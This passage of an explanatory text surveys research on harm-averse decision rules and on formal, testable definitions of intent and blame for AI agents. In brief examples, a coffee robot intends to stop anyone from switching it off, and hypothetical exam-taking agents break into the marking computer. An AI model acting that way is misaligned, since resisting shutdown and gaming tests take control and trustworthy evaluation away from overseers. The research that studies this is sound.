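Li, Wu and Shi deal with the missing information differently in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Like Richens and colleagues, they subtract a weighted penalty for harm from each outcome, but base the penalty on the estimated harm rate relative to a reference treatment. A standard learning algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest total over a series of treatments.

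In one small example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the surgeries leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Switching to medication at the second step lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate from a half to a quarter.

Unlike that example, real data never include every potential outcome. To estimate harm, the researchers assume that a patient's outcomes under the two treatments follow bell curves with a known correlation. Suppose a treatment raises the average outcome by one point, and outcomes under each treatment have a standard deviation of one point. The treatment then harms 24% of patients if the correlation is 0, 16% if it is 0.5, and none if it is 1. All three correlations are consistent with the same data, so the researchers recommend trying several.

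The paper tests the method on 60-month records of 8,916 patients with HIV. It calls the dataset real-world, but the patients are synthetic. The policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%. With penalty weights of 5 and 7, the harm-averse policies had harm rates between 6.5% and 11.3%. Compared with the policy that ignored harm, their harm rates were 58% to 76% lower and their average outcomes were 13% to 19% lower. The treatments recorded in the data did worse than all of these policies on both measures, with an average outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38%.

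The size of the reduction is uncertain. The paper reports the same harm rate for the policy that ignores harm whether the assumed correlation is 0, 0.5 or 1, although the formula for harm depends on the correlation. Because nobody can observe the second outcome for any patient, all these harm rates are estimates from the same kind of model that the software used to choose its treatments.

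## Should a decision system count harm more heavily than missed benefit?

"First, do no harm" is an old maxim of medical ethics. As a rule for decisions, it could mean that killing a patient who would have lived is worse than failing to save one who could have lived. The harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues follows this idea, and statisticians have proposed similar rules for choosing treatments from data. Critics think a decision-maker needs only average outcomes, and they have found cases where the rules recommend strange choices.

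### Killing and failing to save

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, begin with the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless its driver turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Someone who thinks the driver should not turn it may believe that killing is worse than letting die. Ben-Michael and colleagues define a utility for a decision-maker who holds this belief about treatments. The utility is counterfactual because it depends on what would happen to the patient both with and without treatment, and asymmetric because giving a harmful treatment and withholding a beneficial one can have different weights.

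The table gives the value of treating a patient rather than leaving her untreated. Saving a life adds g, taking one subtracts l, and the treatment itself subtracts c.

| | Would live untreated | Would die untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Would live if treated | −c | g − c |
| Would die if treated | −l − c | −c |

If the treatment costs nothing, the system should use it when g times the share of patients it saves is at least l times the share it kills. Treatment 2 from the earlier example saves 40 of every 100 patients and kills 10, so the system should use it if l is at most four times g. This corresponds to a harm weight of up to 3 in Richens and colleagues' formula.

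But a trial cannot determine these shares, and can show only that treatment 2 kills at most 20 of every 100 patients. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore pick a comparison policy and choose the option whose worst possible shortfall against it is smallest. The result depends heavily on the comparison:

- Against treating nobody, the system uses treatment 2 only if l is at most 2.5 times g, because in the worst case the treatment saves 50 patients and kills 20.
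- Against the policy that someone who knew the true shares would choose, the limit is four times g.
- Against treating everybody, the system uses treatment 2 whatever l is.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also applied the method to right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure, and found that the recommendations varied substantially with the weights and the comparison policy.

Mueller and Pearl's hypothetical drug shows why someone might want an asymmetric rule. The drug raises average survival equally for men and women, but it saves 49% of men and kills 21%, while killing no women. Koch and Imai point out that comparing average survival would miss this difference. An asymmetric rule gives the drug to every woman. But if the weight on a death the drug causes (l) is more than about 2.3 times the weight on a life it saves (g), the rule withholds the drug from any man whose preference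 the doctor doesn't know.

*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) raises the question of whether there is any ethical reason to refuse men such a drug when it helps them on average. It proposes maximising the benefit to society while keeping potential harm at an acceptable level. A limit removes the need to weigh one death against another, but somebody still has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

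### Deciding by averages

In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud question whether harm should count more than missed benefit. Withholding a drug from a patient it would kill saves a life, and so does giving it to a patient it would save. A rule that counts harm more heavily gives more weight to the first decision only because it classes treating as doing something and not treating as doing nothing.

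They also doubt that medical ethics supports the rule. According to a standard textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, doctors must avoid imposing risks of harm as well as harm itself, and are at fault if they depart from a standard of due care. Trials often lead the profession to accept two treatments as equally good on average. A doctor can then meet the standard with either one, even if each kills some patients whom the other would have saved. If meeting the standard is enough to satisfy "do no harm", the maxim cannot forbid all counterfactual harm.

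Sarvet and Stensrud therefore say that a treatment does "interventionist harm" to a patient if people with the same relevant features have lower average utility with the treatment than without it. The relevant features are facts measured before treatment that the decision-maker can use to tell which option is better on average.

By this definition, treatment 2 does no harm compared with no treatment, because it raises average survival. But if the hospital acquires a test for the fatal allergy, treatment 2 does interventionist harm to patients who test positive, since none of them survive it and half would survive untreated. The same drug given to the same allergic patient therefore counts as harmful only once the test exists. This is a strange description of what happened to the patient, but it makes sense in a decision rule, because doctors can only act on what they know.

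The definition also gives doctors a way to decide who should take Mueller and Pearl's drug. A patient's own preference can be a relevant feature, so a doctor can ask a man whether he would choose the drug. Survival rates among men with the same preference then show that each man should have what he prefers, even if the doctor doesn't know what share of all men the drug would kill. Sarvet and Stensrud prove more generally that, for life-or-death outcomes, adding records of people's own choices to a trial improves decisions based on averages exactly when it raises the lower bound on the share of people harmed.

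Sarvet and Stensrud's most basic objection is that nobody can observe how well a counterfactual rule has done. A patient who recovers does not know whether the drug saved her. They say there is no direct evidence that people divide into those a drug would save and those it would kill. In their view, a government that based policy on this division would force everyone to accept "an unverifiable metaphysics". They say they promote neither approach, but they quote a harsher verdict from the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, who call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" and warn that using it will do real harm.

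Courts rely on unobservable comparisons of this kind when they apply the but-for test. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that survival rates are enough to decide liability if a doctor is liable only when the treatment was certain to kill a patient who would otherwise have lived. The survival rate must then be 0% with the treatment and 100% without it. But under the more lenient standard that Pearl describes, it only has to be more likely than not that the patient would have lived. Survival rates are often not enough to determine that, as with the patients who die on treatment 2.

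### Two revolvers

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2025) tests the asymmetric rule on a choice with an obvious answer. A player has to use one of two guns. The first, which is the status quo, kills with probability one in six, and the second kills with probability one in seven. The question is whether to switch. The rule counts a life saved by switching as half a point and a life lost by switching as minus one point.

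If the two guns' outcomes are independent, the chance that the player would survive with the first gun but die with the second is 5/6 × 1/7, or 5/42. Multiplying in the same way gives the other chances.

| What the guns would do | Chance | Value of switching | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both spare him | 30/42 | 0 | 0 |
| Both kill him | 1/42 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first kills him | 6/42 | +0.5 | +3/42 |
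| Only the second kills him | 5/42 | −1 | −5/42 |
| Total | 1 | | −2/42 = −1/21 |

Under the rule, the system should therefore stay with the deadlier gun. Even weighting harm mildly more than benefit has this effect, because switching is better only if a life saved counts more than five-sixths as much as a life lost.

The result depends on assuming independence. If the second gun killed only players whom the first would also have killed, switching would save one player in 42, kill nobody, and score +1/84. Each gun's death rate would be the same under either assumption, so we could not tell from death records which assumption was right.

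Gelman and Mikhaeil trace the absurd answer to the assumption that each player has a fixed outcome for each gun. The outcome depends on the spin of the cylinder, not on the player. They therefore compare chances of survival instead, which are 5/6 and 6/7. Switching raises every player's chance by 1/42. Half of that gain is 1/84, so the rule now recommends the safer gun. This remedy requires dropping the usual assumption that a person who receives a given treatment has only one possible outcome.

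Gelman and Mikhaeil keep the asymmetry for cases in which the outcome depends on the person. Suppose two antidotes for an otherwise fatal snakebite each fail only in people with a particular genetic condition. One person in six has the condition that makes the current antidote fail, one in seven has the condition that makes the new one fail, and the conditions are independent. Doctors must give everyone the same antidote. The probabilities match those for the guns, but switching would now kill particular people, the five in 42 for whom only the new antidote fails. In this case Gelman and Mikhaeil accept the rule's preference for the current antidote.

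Some cases are harder to classify as fixed or random. Suppose a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by six, and could instead lose those whose number is divisible by seven. Each customer's outcome is fixed, but as arbitrary as the spin of a revolver's cylinder. Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat these outcomes as random too. They conclude that the right model depends on why one wants an asymmetric rule.

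### Three treatments for tuberculosis

A different problem can arise when there are more than two options. Sawant and Stensrud imagine a patient with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made her ill. They rank six possible outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects) and use the ranks as utilities.

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome | Average utility |
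|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

A hospital that looked at average utility would be indifferent between the three options. Suppose instead that it adopts a new option whenever at least as many patients would do better on it as would do worse. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for everyone they cure, which is half the patients, and for anyone who would have died untreated but instead gets the resistant disease, which adds up to a sixth. The other rows follow from similar reasoning.

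| Switch | Share better off | Share worse off | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 | Switch |
| Strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 | Switch |
| No treatment to weak antibiotics | 1/6 to 1/3 | 2/3 to 5/6 | Do not switch |

Each new drug is at least as good as the option before it, yet the last is worse than the first. Preferences that form a cycle like this are called intransitive.

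The circle arises partly because the rule counts people and ignores how much each gains or loses, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea. Giving harm more weight doesn't fix this. If harm counts more than twice as much as benefit, the rule rejects all three switches but still treats large and small harms alike.

The harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues does take the size of losses into account, and with one fixed baseline it gives each option a single score, so its rankings cannot be circular. But if the baseline is always the treatment in current use, any penalty on harm makes the hospital keep that treatment, because all three options have the same average utility and every switch leaves somebody worse off.

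Ranking treatments by average utility always gives a consistent order, but that order depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If the outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment comes last. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed. Sawant and Stensrud say that suitable utilities could produce any order of the three options. Their preferred approach avoids circular rankings, but the hospital still has to decide how much worse one outcome is than another.

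### Preferences about what would have happened

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that people choose as if they were maximising expected utility if their preferences satisfy four axioms. The first is that they can compare any two options, and the second is that their preferences never run in a circle. The third, the independence axiom, is that if they prefer one option to another, they still do when each is mixed with the same chance of a third option. The fourth is that small enough changes in probability do not reverse a preference. Gelman and Mikhaeil say that asymmetric utilities violate these axioms, and Sawant and Stensrud's circle of preferences seems to be an example.

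Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that the axioms should apply to preferences about a decision together with the patient's outcomes under every available option, whereas the critics apply them to preferences about what actually happens to the patient (the realised outcome). They show that preferences of the first kind satisfy the four axioms if and only if they maximise some expected counterfactual utility. The proof treats each combination of a decision and a full set of potential outcomes as a single result, then applies the 1944 theorem.

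Adding a fifth axiom, that outcomes under the options not chosen are irrelevant, makes the utility an ordinary one. People who accept all five axioms should ignore counterfactual harm when choosing a treatment, but those who reject the fifth can care about it without contradicting themselves.

This removes the circle in the tuberculosis example. Giving strong antibiotics instead of nothing now counts as a different choice from giving them instead of weak antibiotics. The three comparisons involve six such choices, each appearing only once, so they cannot form a circle. However, this does not help a hospital that considers the switches one at a time. If outcomes under the three options are independent, it would pay a little to move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and back to no treatment.

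Koch and colleagues suggest that a hospital choosing among all three options should evaluate them together. This always gives a consistent ranking, but the order of two options can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose the hospital scores each option by the average number of alternatives that would have been worse for the patient. If outcomes are independent, no treatment scores 1.11, strong antibiotics 1 and weak antibiotics 0.89. Without weak antibiotics, strong antibiotics would score 0.58 and no treatment 0.42. Making weak antibiotics available would therefore change the hospital's choice from strong antibiotics to no treatment.

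### The roulette problem in a courtroom

Koch and colleagues argue that the recommendation about the guns is reasonable in other settings. Suppose a judge can release an arrested person or require cash bail, which may lead to detention. Five in six people avoid being arrested again before trial if released, compared with six in seven if bail is required. If the outcomes under the two options are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for about 14% of people and causes one for about 12%. A judge who thinks it especially bad for the state to cause harm by coercion might therefore prefer release, even though it leads to slightly more arrests.

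This is a sensible preference, but the judge does not need a counterfactual utility to have it. Bail restricts people's liberty whether or not it affects their later conduct. A judge who thought that restriction outweighed the 2.4-point reduction in new arrests would choose release using only average outcomes. We could test whether she cares about counterfactual harm by asking her to compare two towns with these same arrest rates. In one, bail causes no new arrests. In the other, it causes new arrests for 12% of people, perhaps because they lose their jobs while detained, and prevents enough additional arrests to keep the rates the same. If she is more willing to require bail in the first town, her preferences depend on more than average outcomes.

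Koch and colleagues also criticise the proposal to treat potential outcomes as random. Their theorem applies whether outcomes are fixed or random. The answer in the roulette example changes because Gelman and Mikhaeil average each gun's outcomes before applying the asymmetric rule. The rule was written for life and death, and there is more than one way to extend it to chances of survival. They count half of any rise in the chance of survival and all of any fall. Another formula multiplies the chance that one gun kills by the chance that the other spares, and it gives the same values as theirs when every outcome is certain. With the guns' actual chances it gives 0.5 × 1/6 × 6/7 − 5/6 × 1/7, which is −1/21 again.

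Averaging first can also violate the independence axiom. Suppose switching treatments scores half a point if it raises a patient's chance of survival from 0 to 1, and zero if it lowers that chance. A patient with a 40% chance of being saved by the switch and a 60% chance of being killed by it should be a better candidate for switching than a patient it would certainly kill. But switching lowers the first patient's average chance of survival from 60% to 40%, so it scores zero for both patients.

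The most important practical criticism is that the remedy removes the asymmetry it was meant to preserve. When every player has the same chances, it amounts to choosing the gun with the higher survival rate, as an ordinary utility would. Gelman and Mikhaeil can still apply the asymmetry between patients whose chances differ, as in the snakebite example, but they have to decide which differences come from the patient and which from luck.

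### Whether to have such preferences

Koch and colleagues refute the charge that asymmetric preferences are inconsistent. But their theorem covers every counterfactual utility, including one that rewards a doctor for killing patients who would have lived, so consistency is not a reason to adopt any particular one. They say statisticians should work out the best decisions for the utilities they are given, not tell decision-makers which utilities to have.

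That leaves open whose preferences should count when a doctor or a company sets the weights and patients bear the risks. In the snakebite example, patients who don't know their genes have a 5/6 chance of surviving with the current antidote and a 6/7 chance with the new one, so all of them should prefer the new one if they want to live. It doesn't matter to them whether survival depends on fixed genes or a spinning cylinder, because they can't see either. A doctor who keeps the current antidote to avoid causing deaths overrules every patient the rule is supposed to benefit.

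Counting harm more heavily than missed benefit is easier to defend when people know which group they are in. If a test identified the people the new antidote could not help, switching to it would cut their chance of survival from 5/6 to zero for the sake of others, and they could reasonably object. But doctors could then measure the average outcomes in each group and give extra weight to the losses of the group harmed by the switch, without estimating what would have happened to any individual.

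## When did a machine intend what it caused?

Whether an agent intended an outcome depends on what it would have chosen if its options had produced different effects, as in the earlier example of the two nurses.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent using this kind of comparison. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. Someone who waters her plants intends them to grow, because she would have no reason to water them if they were sure to grow anyway.

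### Goals, side effects and means

In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to him, the garage is worth 4, and he doesn't care about the car. Starting the fire is then worth 10. The table shows what leaving the garage alone would be worth.

| If Bob leaves the garage alone | Value to Bob | As good as the fire? |
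|---|---|---|
| Nothing else happens | 4 | No |
| The insurer pays him anyway | 14 | Yes |
| Something else destroys Alice's car | 4 | No |

Bob therefore intended to get the payment but not to destroy the car.

The definition also handles attempts that fail. Suppose a robot surgeon operates on patients who would certainly die without surgery and have a 10% chance of surviving with it. If each survival is worth 1 to the robot, operating is worth 0.1 per patient on average and not operating is worth 0. If the patients whom surgery saves were certain to survive without it, not operating would also be worth 0.1, so the robot intends to save them. If the patients who die in surgery were certain to die without it, not operating would still be worth 0, so the robot doesn't intend their deaths, even though death is nine times as likely as survival.

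Agents also intend the means to their goals. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes. If any of these steps were guaranteed to happen without the robot's help, the robot could skip that step and do just as well. It therefore intends to stay switched on, but only as a means to getting the coffee.

What an agent intends depends on what it believes. In a well-known philosophical example, a man on his way to kill his uncle is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him that way, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle.

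### Several reasons for one act

Ward and colleagues build on a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They describe an agent by its utilities, the causal models it considers possible and the probability it gives to each, and they assume that it maximises expected utility. The agent intends to affect a set of outcomes S by doing action a if two conditions hold:

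1. For at least one alternative action a′, the expected utility of a is no higher than the expected utility of a′ with the outcomes in S fixed as they would be under a.
2. No smaller part of S satisfies the first condition.

The definition uses sets of outcomes because an agent can have several reasons for one act. Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Suppose each death is worth 50 to him, and planting the bomb carries a 10% chance of jail, which is worth −200. Planting it is then worth 50 + 50 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, not planting the bomb would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant it. Testing one outcome at a time would therefore imply that he did not intend to kill Rufus, or, by the same reasoning, Sibella. But if both were certain to die, not planting the bomb would be worth 100, so he intended both deaths.

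If Rufus's death were worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's were worth nothing, Rufus's death would satisfy the first condition by itself. The second condition would then exclude Sibella's death, making it a side effect.

We also have to choose which alternatives to consider, much as we have to choose a baseline to measure harm. Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, or one that supports two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. He picks the first, which is worth 8. If the second programme supported five schools instead of two, it would be worth 9, so the definition implies that Daniel intends to support only schools. If we instead compare his choice with doing nothing, doing nothing is as good only if both the five schools and the four clinics are guaranteed support anyway.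 The definition then implies that he intends to support both, which seems right.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an action with a natural default, such as doing nothing, and sometimes also with what society regards as the moral choice. Suppose a man saves one person instead of two others because saving the two would ruin his new shoes. If we compare his action only with doing nothing, he intends just to save that person. If we also compare it with saving the two, he intends to protect his shoes as well.

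### Outcomes that the agent could not influence

These conditions can show that the robot surgeon intends to affect whether a patient lives, but not which result it intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends the best result its action could produce. Ward and colleagues object that the agent may have no influence over that result.

For example, suppose some patients' tumours disappear without treatment, and they recover fully whether or not the robot operates. The others survive only if it operates, and then with lasting damage. Full recovery is the best possible result, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the robot intends full recovery and does not intend survival with damage. This is the wrong way round, because the surgery helps only the patients who survive with damage.

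Ward and colleagues fix this by guaranteeing an outcome only under particular background conditions, and under no more of them than necessary. In one example, a spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. He intentionally causes a submarine to enter the minefield if it receives the signal and follows it, but not if the signal is lost and the submarine heads there by chance, because it would then have gone there whatever he did.

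They prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if, in its own model of the world, its decision was a cause of that outcome. So if the first of the two poisoners knows that the second would otherwise kill the man the same evening, the first does not intentionally cause the man to be dead by midnight. If that were all the first poisoner wanted, he would not have needed to act, so he must have had another reason, such as wanting to kill the man himself.

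### Degrees of blame

An agent can deserve blame for an outcome it did not intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1 for each action and outcome. Compared with one alternative action, it is

δ × (N − c) / N

- δ is how much more likely the outcome was under the action than under the alternative, or zero if it was no more likely.
- c is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent, or zero if it would have cost no more.
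- N is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger it is, the less the cost excuses the agent.

The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure for any alternative. In one of their examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. If someone pulls it, five will still die, and the sixth will die with probability 0.2. A person who does nothing is not to blame for the five deaths, because he could not have prevented them. His blameworthiness for the sixth is 0.8 if pulling the lever has no cost to him. If pulling it would cause him an injury with a cost of 30, and N is 100, the figure falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

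In the trolley problem, a bystander who diverts the trolley from five people towards one has a blameworthiness of 1 for the one death, but he does not intend it. In a variant, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the loop. Hitting him is a means of saving the others, so the bystander intends it. People usually judge diverting the trolley less acceptable in this version.

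Intent and blame can also require different probabilities. Intent depends on what the agent actually believed, but a drunk driver who thought an accident unlikely should not escape blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow blame to depend on the probabilities the agent ought to have had.

The formula can assign little blame to each member of a group for an outcome they could have prevented together. If each of many fishermen reasonably expects the others to overfish, each has little blame for the collapse of the stocks. *Responsibility and Blame*, an earlier paper by Chockler and Halpern, proposed a way to spread responsibility across a group. For example, each voter is less responsible for a candidate's win if the vote is 11–0 than if it is 6–5. The paper defines an agent's degree of blame as its average responsibility over the situations it considered possible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner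 think this could help to divide a group's blame among its members.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

Designers may want to know what a system would gain from influencing before they build it. They can often rule out possibilities with a causal influence diagram, which shows a decision, the agent's utility and other variables, with arrows from causes to effects. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, use the example of a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants her students to do well in a test. Their diagram includes these arrows:

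- decision → attendance → test results
- decision → test results
- student illness → attendance
- number of graduate students → attendance
- reviews of the lecturer's latest paper → decision

The lecturer can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if a path of arrows leads from her decision, through that variable, to her utility (here, the test results). Attendance is on such a path. Illness affects the results, but no arrow leads from her decision to illness, so she cannot use it to influence them. She knows what the reviews say and might let them affect her decision, but she cannot change them by putting a lecture online.

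A path shows only that the incentive is possible. To check whether it exists, we change only the decision's effect on attendance. Suppose it is best to keep the lecture offline, and putting it online would halve attendance. We keep the lecture offline in the model but halve attendance anyway. If this changes the expected test results, and the same is true for every other equally good policy, the lecturer has an instrumental control incentive on attendance.

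Ward and colleagues prove that the same path rule applies to intent. In Bob's case, arrows lead from the fire to the payment and from the payment to his utility. An arrow also leads from the fire to Alice's car, but no path leads from the car to his utility, so he cannot have intended to destroy it. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, explains that the incentive still differs from intent, because the incentive concerns what matters under every optimal policy in the real world, while intent concerns why an agent chose its actual policy, given its beliefs.

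Carey adds a second test of intent, which removes the agent's influence instead of guaranteeing the outcome. If the coffee robot followed its plan but lost its ability to stay on, it would do no better than if it had never tried, so it intends to stay on by this test too.

Removing an incentive does not prevent side effects. Bob has no incentive to destroy the car, but his plan destroys it. Designers can add a penalty for side effects like those in the earlier vase and kitchen robot examples. But as Carey points out, the penalty gives the system a new incentive to control the variable it is supposed to leave alone, to keep that variable near its baseline value.

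The diagram must also be correct. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that predict the same data under every policy, although only one in each pair shows the incentives correctly. Records of a system's actions are therefore not always enough to identify its incentives.

### Foreseen but unwanted results

Criminal law distinguishes direct intent, in which the result is a goal or a means to one, from oblique intent, in which the person foresees the result as practically certain but does not want it. The definitions so far capture only direct intent. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) uses an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales to show why this is a problem. A man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance, knowing that the explosion will kill everyone on board.

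Suppose the insurance payment is worth 100 to the bomber, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the passengers' deaths are worth −10. Planting the bomb is then worth 90. If the insurer were certain to pay anyway, going shopping would be worth 101, and he would prefer it to planting the bomb, so he intended to get the money. If the passengers were certain to die anyway, going shopping would be worth −9, and he would still prefer to plant the bomb, so he did not directly intend their deaths. Without another concept of intent, a mass murderer could defend himself by saying that he was only after the money.

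In England and Wales, a judge tells jurors in such a case that they may not infer intent unless they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and that the defendant realised this. The Model Penal Code, on which many US states have based their criminal law, instead has a separate category for people who act "knowingly", meaning they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause the result.

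Ashton adds a definition of oblique intent. If an agent directly intends one outcome, it obliquely intends a separate side effect when either of two probabilities is above a chosen threshold:

- the probability of the side effect, given the action
- the probability of the side effect, given that the action succeeds

The second probability matters when a plan is unlikely to work. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably survive. But if the insurer pays, the bomb must have exploded and killed them. The man therefore obliquely intends their deaths, just as he directly intends to collect the money despite the poor odds.

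By the same definition, Bob obliquely intends to destroy Alice's car. But the robot surgeon does not obliquely intend its patient's death, even if we set the threshold below 90%, because Ashton requires the side effect to be separate from the intended result, and death is the failure to achieve survival.

The definition includes harmless side effects, so the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping, which Ashton calls slightly strange. It can also cover the injuries that a surgeon knowingly inflicts during a life-saving operation. Ashton notes that lawyers excuse these injuries under other doctrines, such as necessity, so a complete account of guilt needs more than a definition of intent.

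### Inferring intent from behaviour

Nobody can directly read a trained system's utilities and beliefs, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version of their test. Experimenters watch what a system does, change its environment so that an outcome is guaranteed, and watch again. If the system changes its policy, they infer that it intended the outcome.

The test has been applied to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. Researchers had trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not the reason for its policy. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it, so by this test it had intended to get the coin.

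Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023:

| Original prompt | GPT-4's response | Change to the prompt | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | Tells the user to call for emergency help | An ambulance is already on the way | Recommends aspirin, barring an allergy |
| GPT-4 must make the user say "banana" | Hints at a long yellow fruit | The user has already said "banana" | Stops hinting |
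| Same instruction | Same hint | The user has said "apple" | Keeps hinting |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making an explosive | Translates them | The user already knows how to make it | Refuses |

The first row is evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get emergency help. The next two suggest that it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". In a further test, GPT-4 learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It hinted at monkeys until the user said "monkey", then moved on to bananas, as we would expect if getting the user to say "monkey" was a means to its goal.

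Taken literally, the last row implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make an explosive. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the new prompt named the explosive. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the new wording may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the new prompt changed more than the outcome it was meant to guarantee. The demonstrations use individual prompts, so they do not show how often GPT-4 would respond the same way.

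The behavioural test could also help investigators who suspect more than one motive. Suppose software agents taking an exam break into the computer that marks it, perhaps to get the answers or perhaps to find out how the marking works. Investigators could repeat the exam, first with the marking scheme in plain view and then with the answers, and see in which case the break-ins stop.

The results show what the agents intended only if the agents adapted to the change. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their original definition if the system chooses an optimal policy after every possible change, and switches policies only when this makes it strictly better off. A person who drives to the office on a public holiday out of habit violates this assumption, so by the behavioural test she never intended to get to work. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 approximately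 satisfied the assumption, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far it holds for language models.

### What behaviour leaves open

Oblique intent depends on what an agent foresaw, so investigators also need to know its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer could learn about these beliefs from the agent's behaviour. They assume that the agent maximises its expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it is observed.

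Even then, they may not be able to tell what it would do elsewhere. In one example, a medical system chooses between treatments A and B, and some of its patients are about to start a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything anyone has seen so far:

| Share of patients with a good outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
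|---|---|---|
| Observed so far | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under the other | 80% | 40% |

A system would choose B for these patients if it had the first model and A if it had the second. Observers who have seen only the first row cannot tell which model it has. Watching the system in more environments can narrow down the possible models. But if observers know only that some part of the environment will change, but not how, they cannot rule out any decision.

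This does not contradict Ward and colleagues, whose experimenters can change the environment and see how the system responds. But some beliefs are hard to identify even with such experiments. Treatment 2 from the earlier example raises survival from 50% to 80%. A system that knows these rates could believe that the drug kills nobody who would have lived, or that it kills 20 in every 100 patients who would have lived. If the system only maximises survival, it will give the drug in either case.

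The choices of a system that penalised harm would depend on both this belief and the weight it gave to harm. Suppose it left patients untreated rather than giving them treatment 2. It might believe that, of every 100 patients treated, the drug kills 20 who would otherwise have lived, and give harm a weight just above 1.5. Or it might believe that the drug kills only five such patients, and give harm a weight just above 6.

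This problem affects oblique intent less, because oblique intent depends on the probability the agent assigned to the side effect, not on who would have escaped it otherwise. If the agent predicts the effects of its actions correctly, investigators can estimate that probability from how often the side effect occurs when the agent acts this way.

### Whether "intent" is the right word

Some researchers think words like "intends" misdescribe these systems. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning against applying such words to language models, and a study of lying whose definition omits intent because intent "is not clearly defined" for language models. Ward and colleagues reply that their own definition of intent solves this problem by giving the word a precise meaning that experimenters can test.

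Bellot and colleagues make a similar case for talking about beliefs, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us predict how bears will respond to a warmer climate, whether or not they actually hold that belief. Likewise, Bellot and colleagues use a causal model to represent a system's decisions without claiming that the system contains one.

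This is a good defence of using the word "intend" to make predictions, but it does not show that these systems have the kind of intentions that matter for guilt. A thermostat also passes the behavioural test, because it stops heating a room that something else has already warmed. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate for systems that better fit the model of a rational agent.

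The answer can also depend on which part of a system we treat as the agent, even though the system and its behaviour don't change. Carey considers software that learns to estimate the future reward from each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole program as an agent that seeks reward, it can have an incentive to influence the future state of its environment, because that affects its reward. If we treat only the part that picks the action as the agent, its influence on the future is a side effect.

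## How can manipulation be told apart from ordinary influence?

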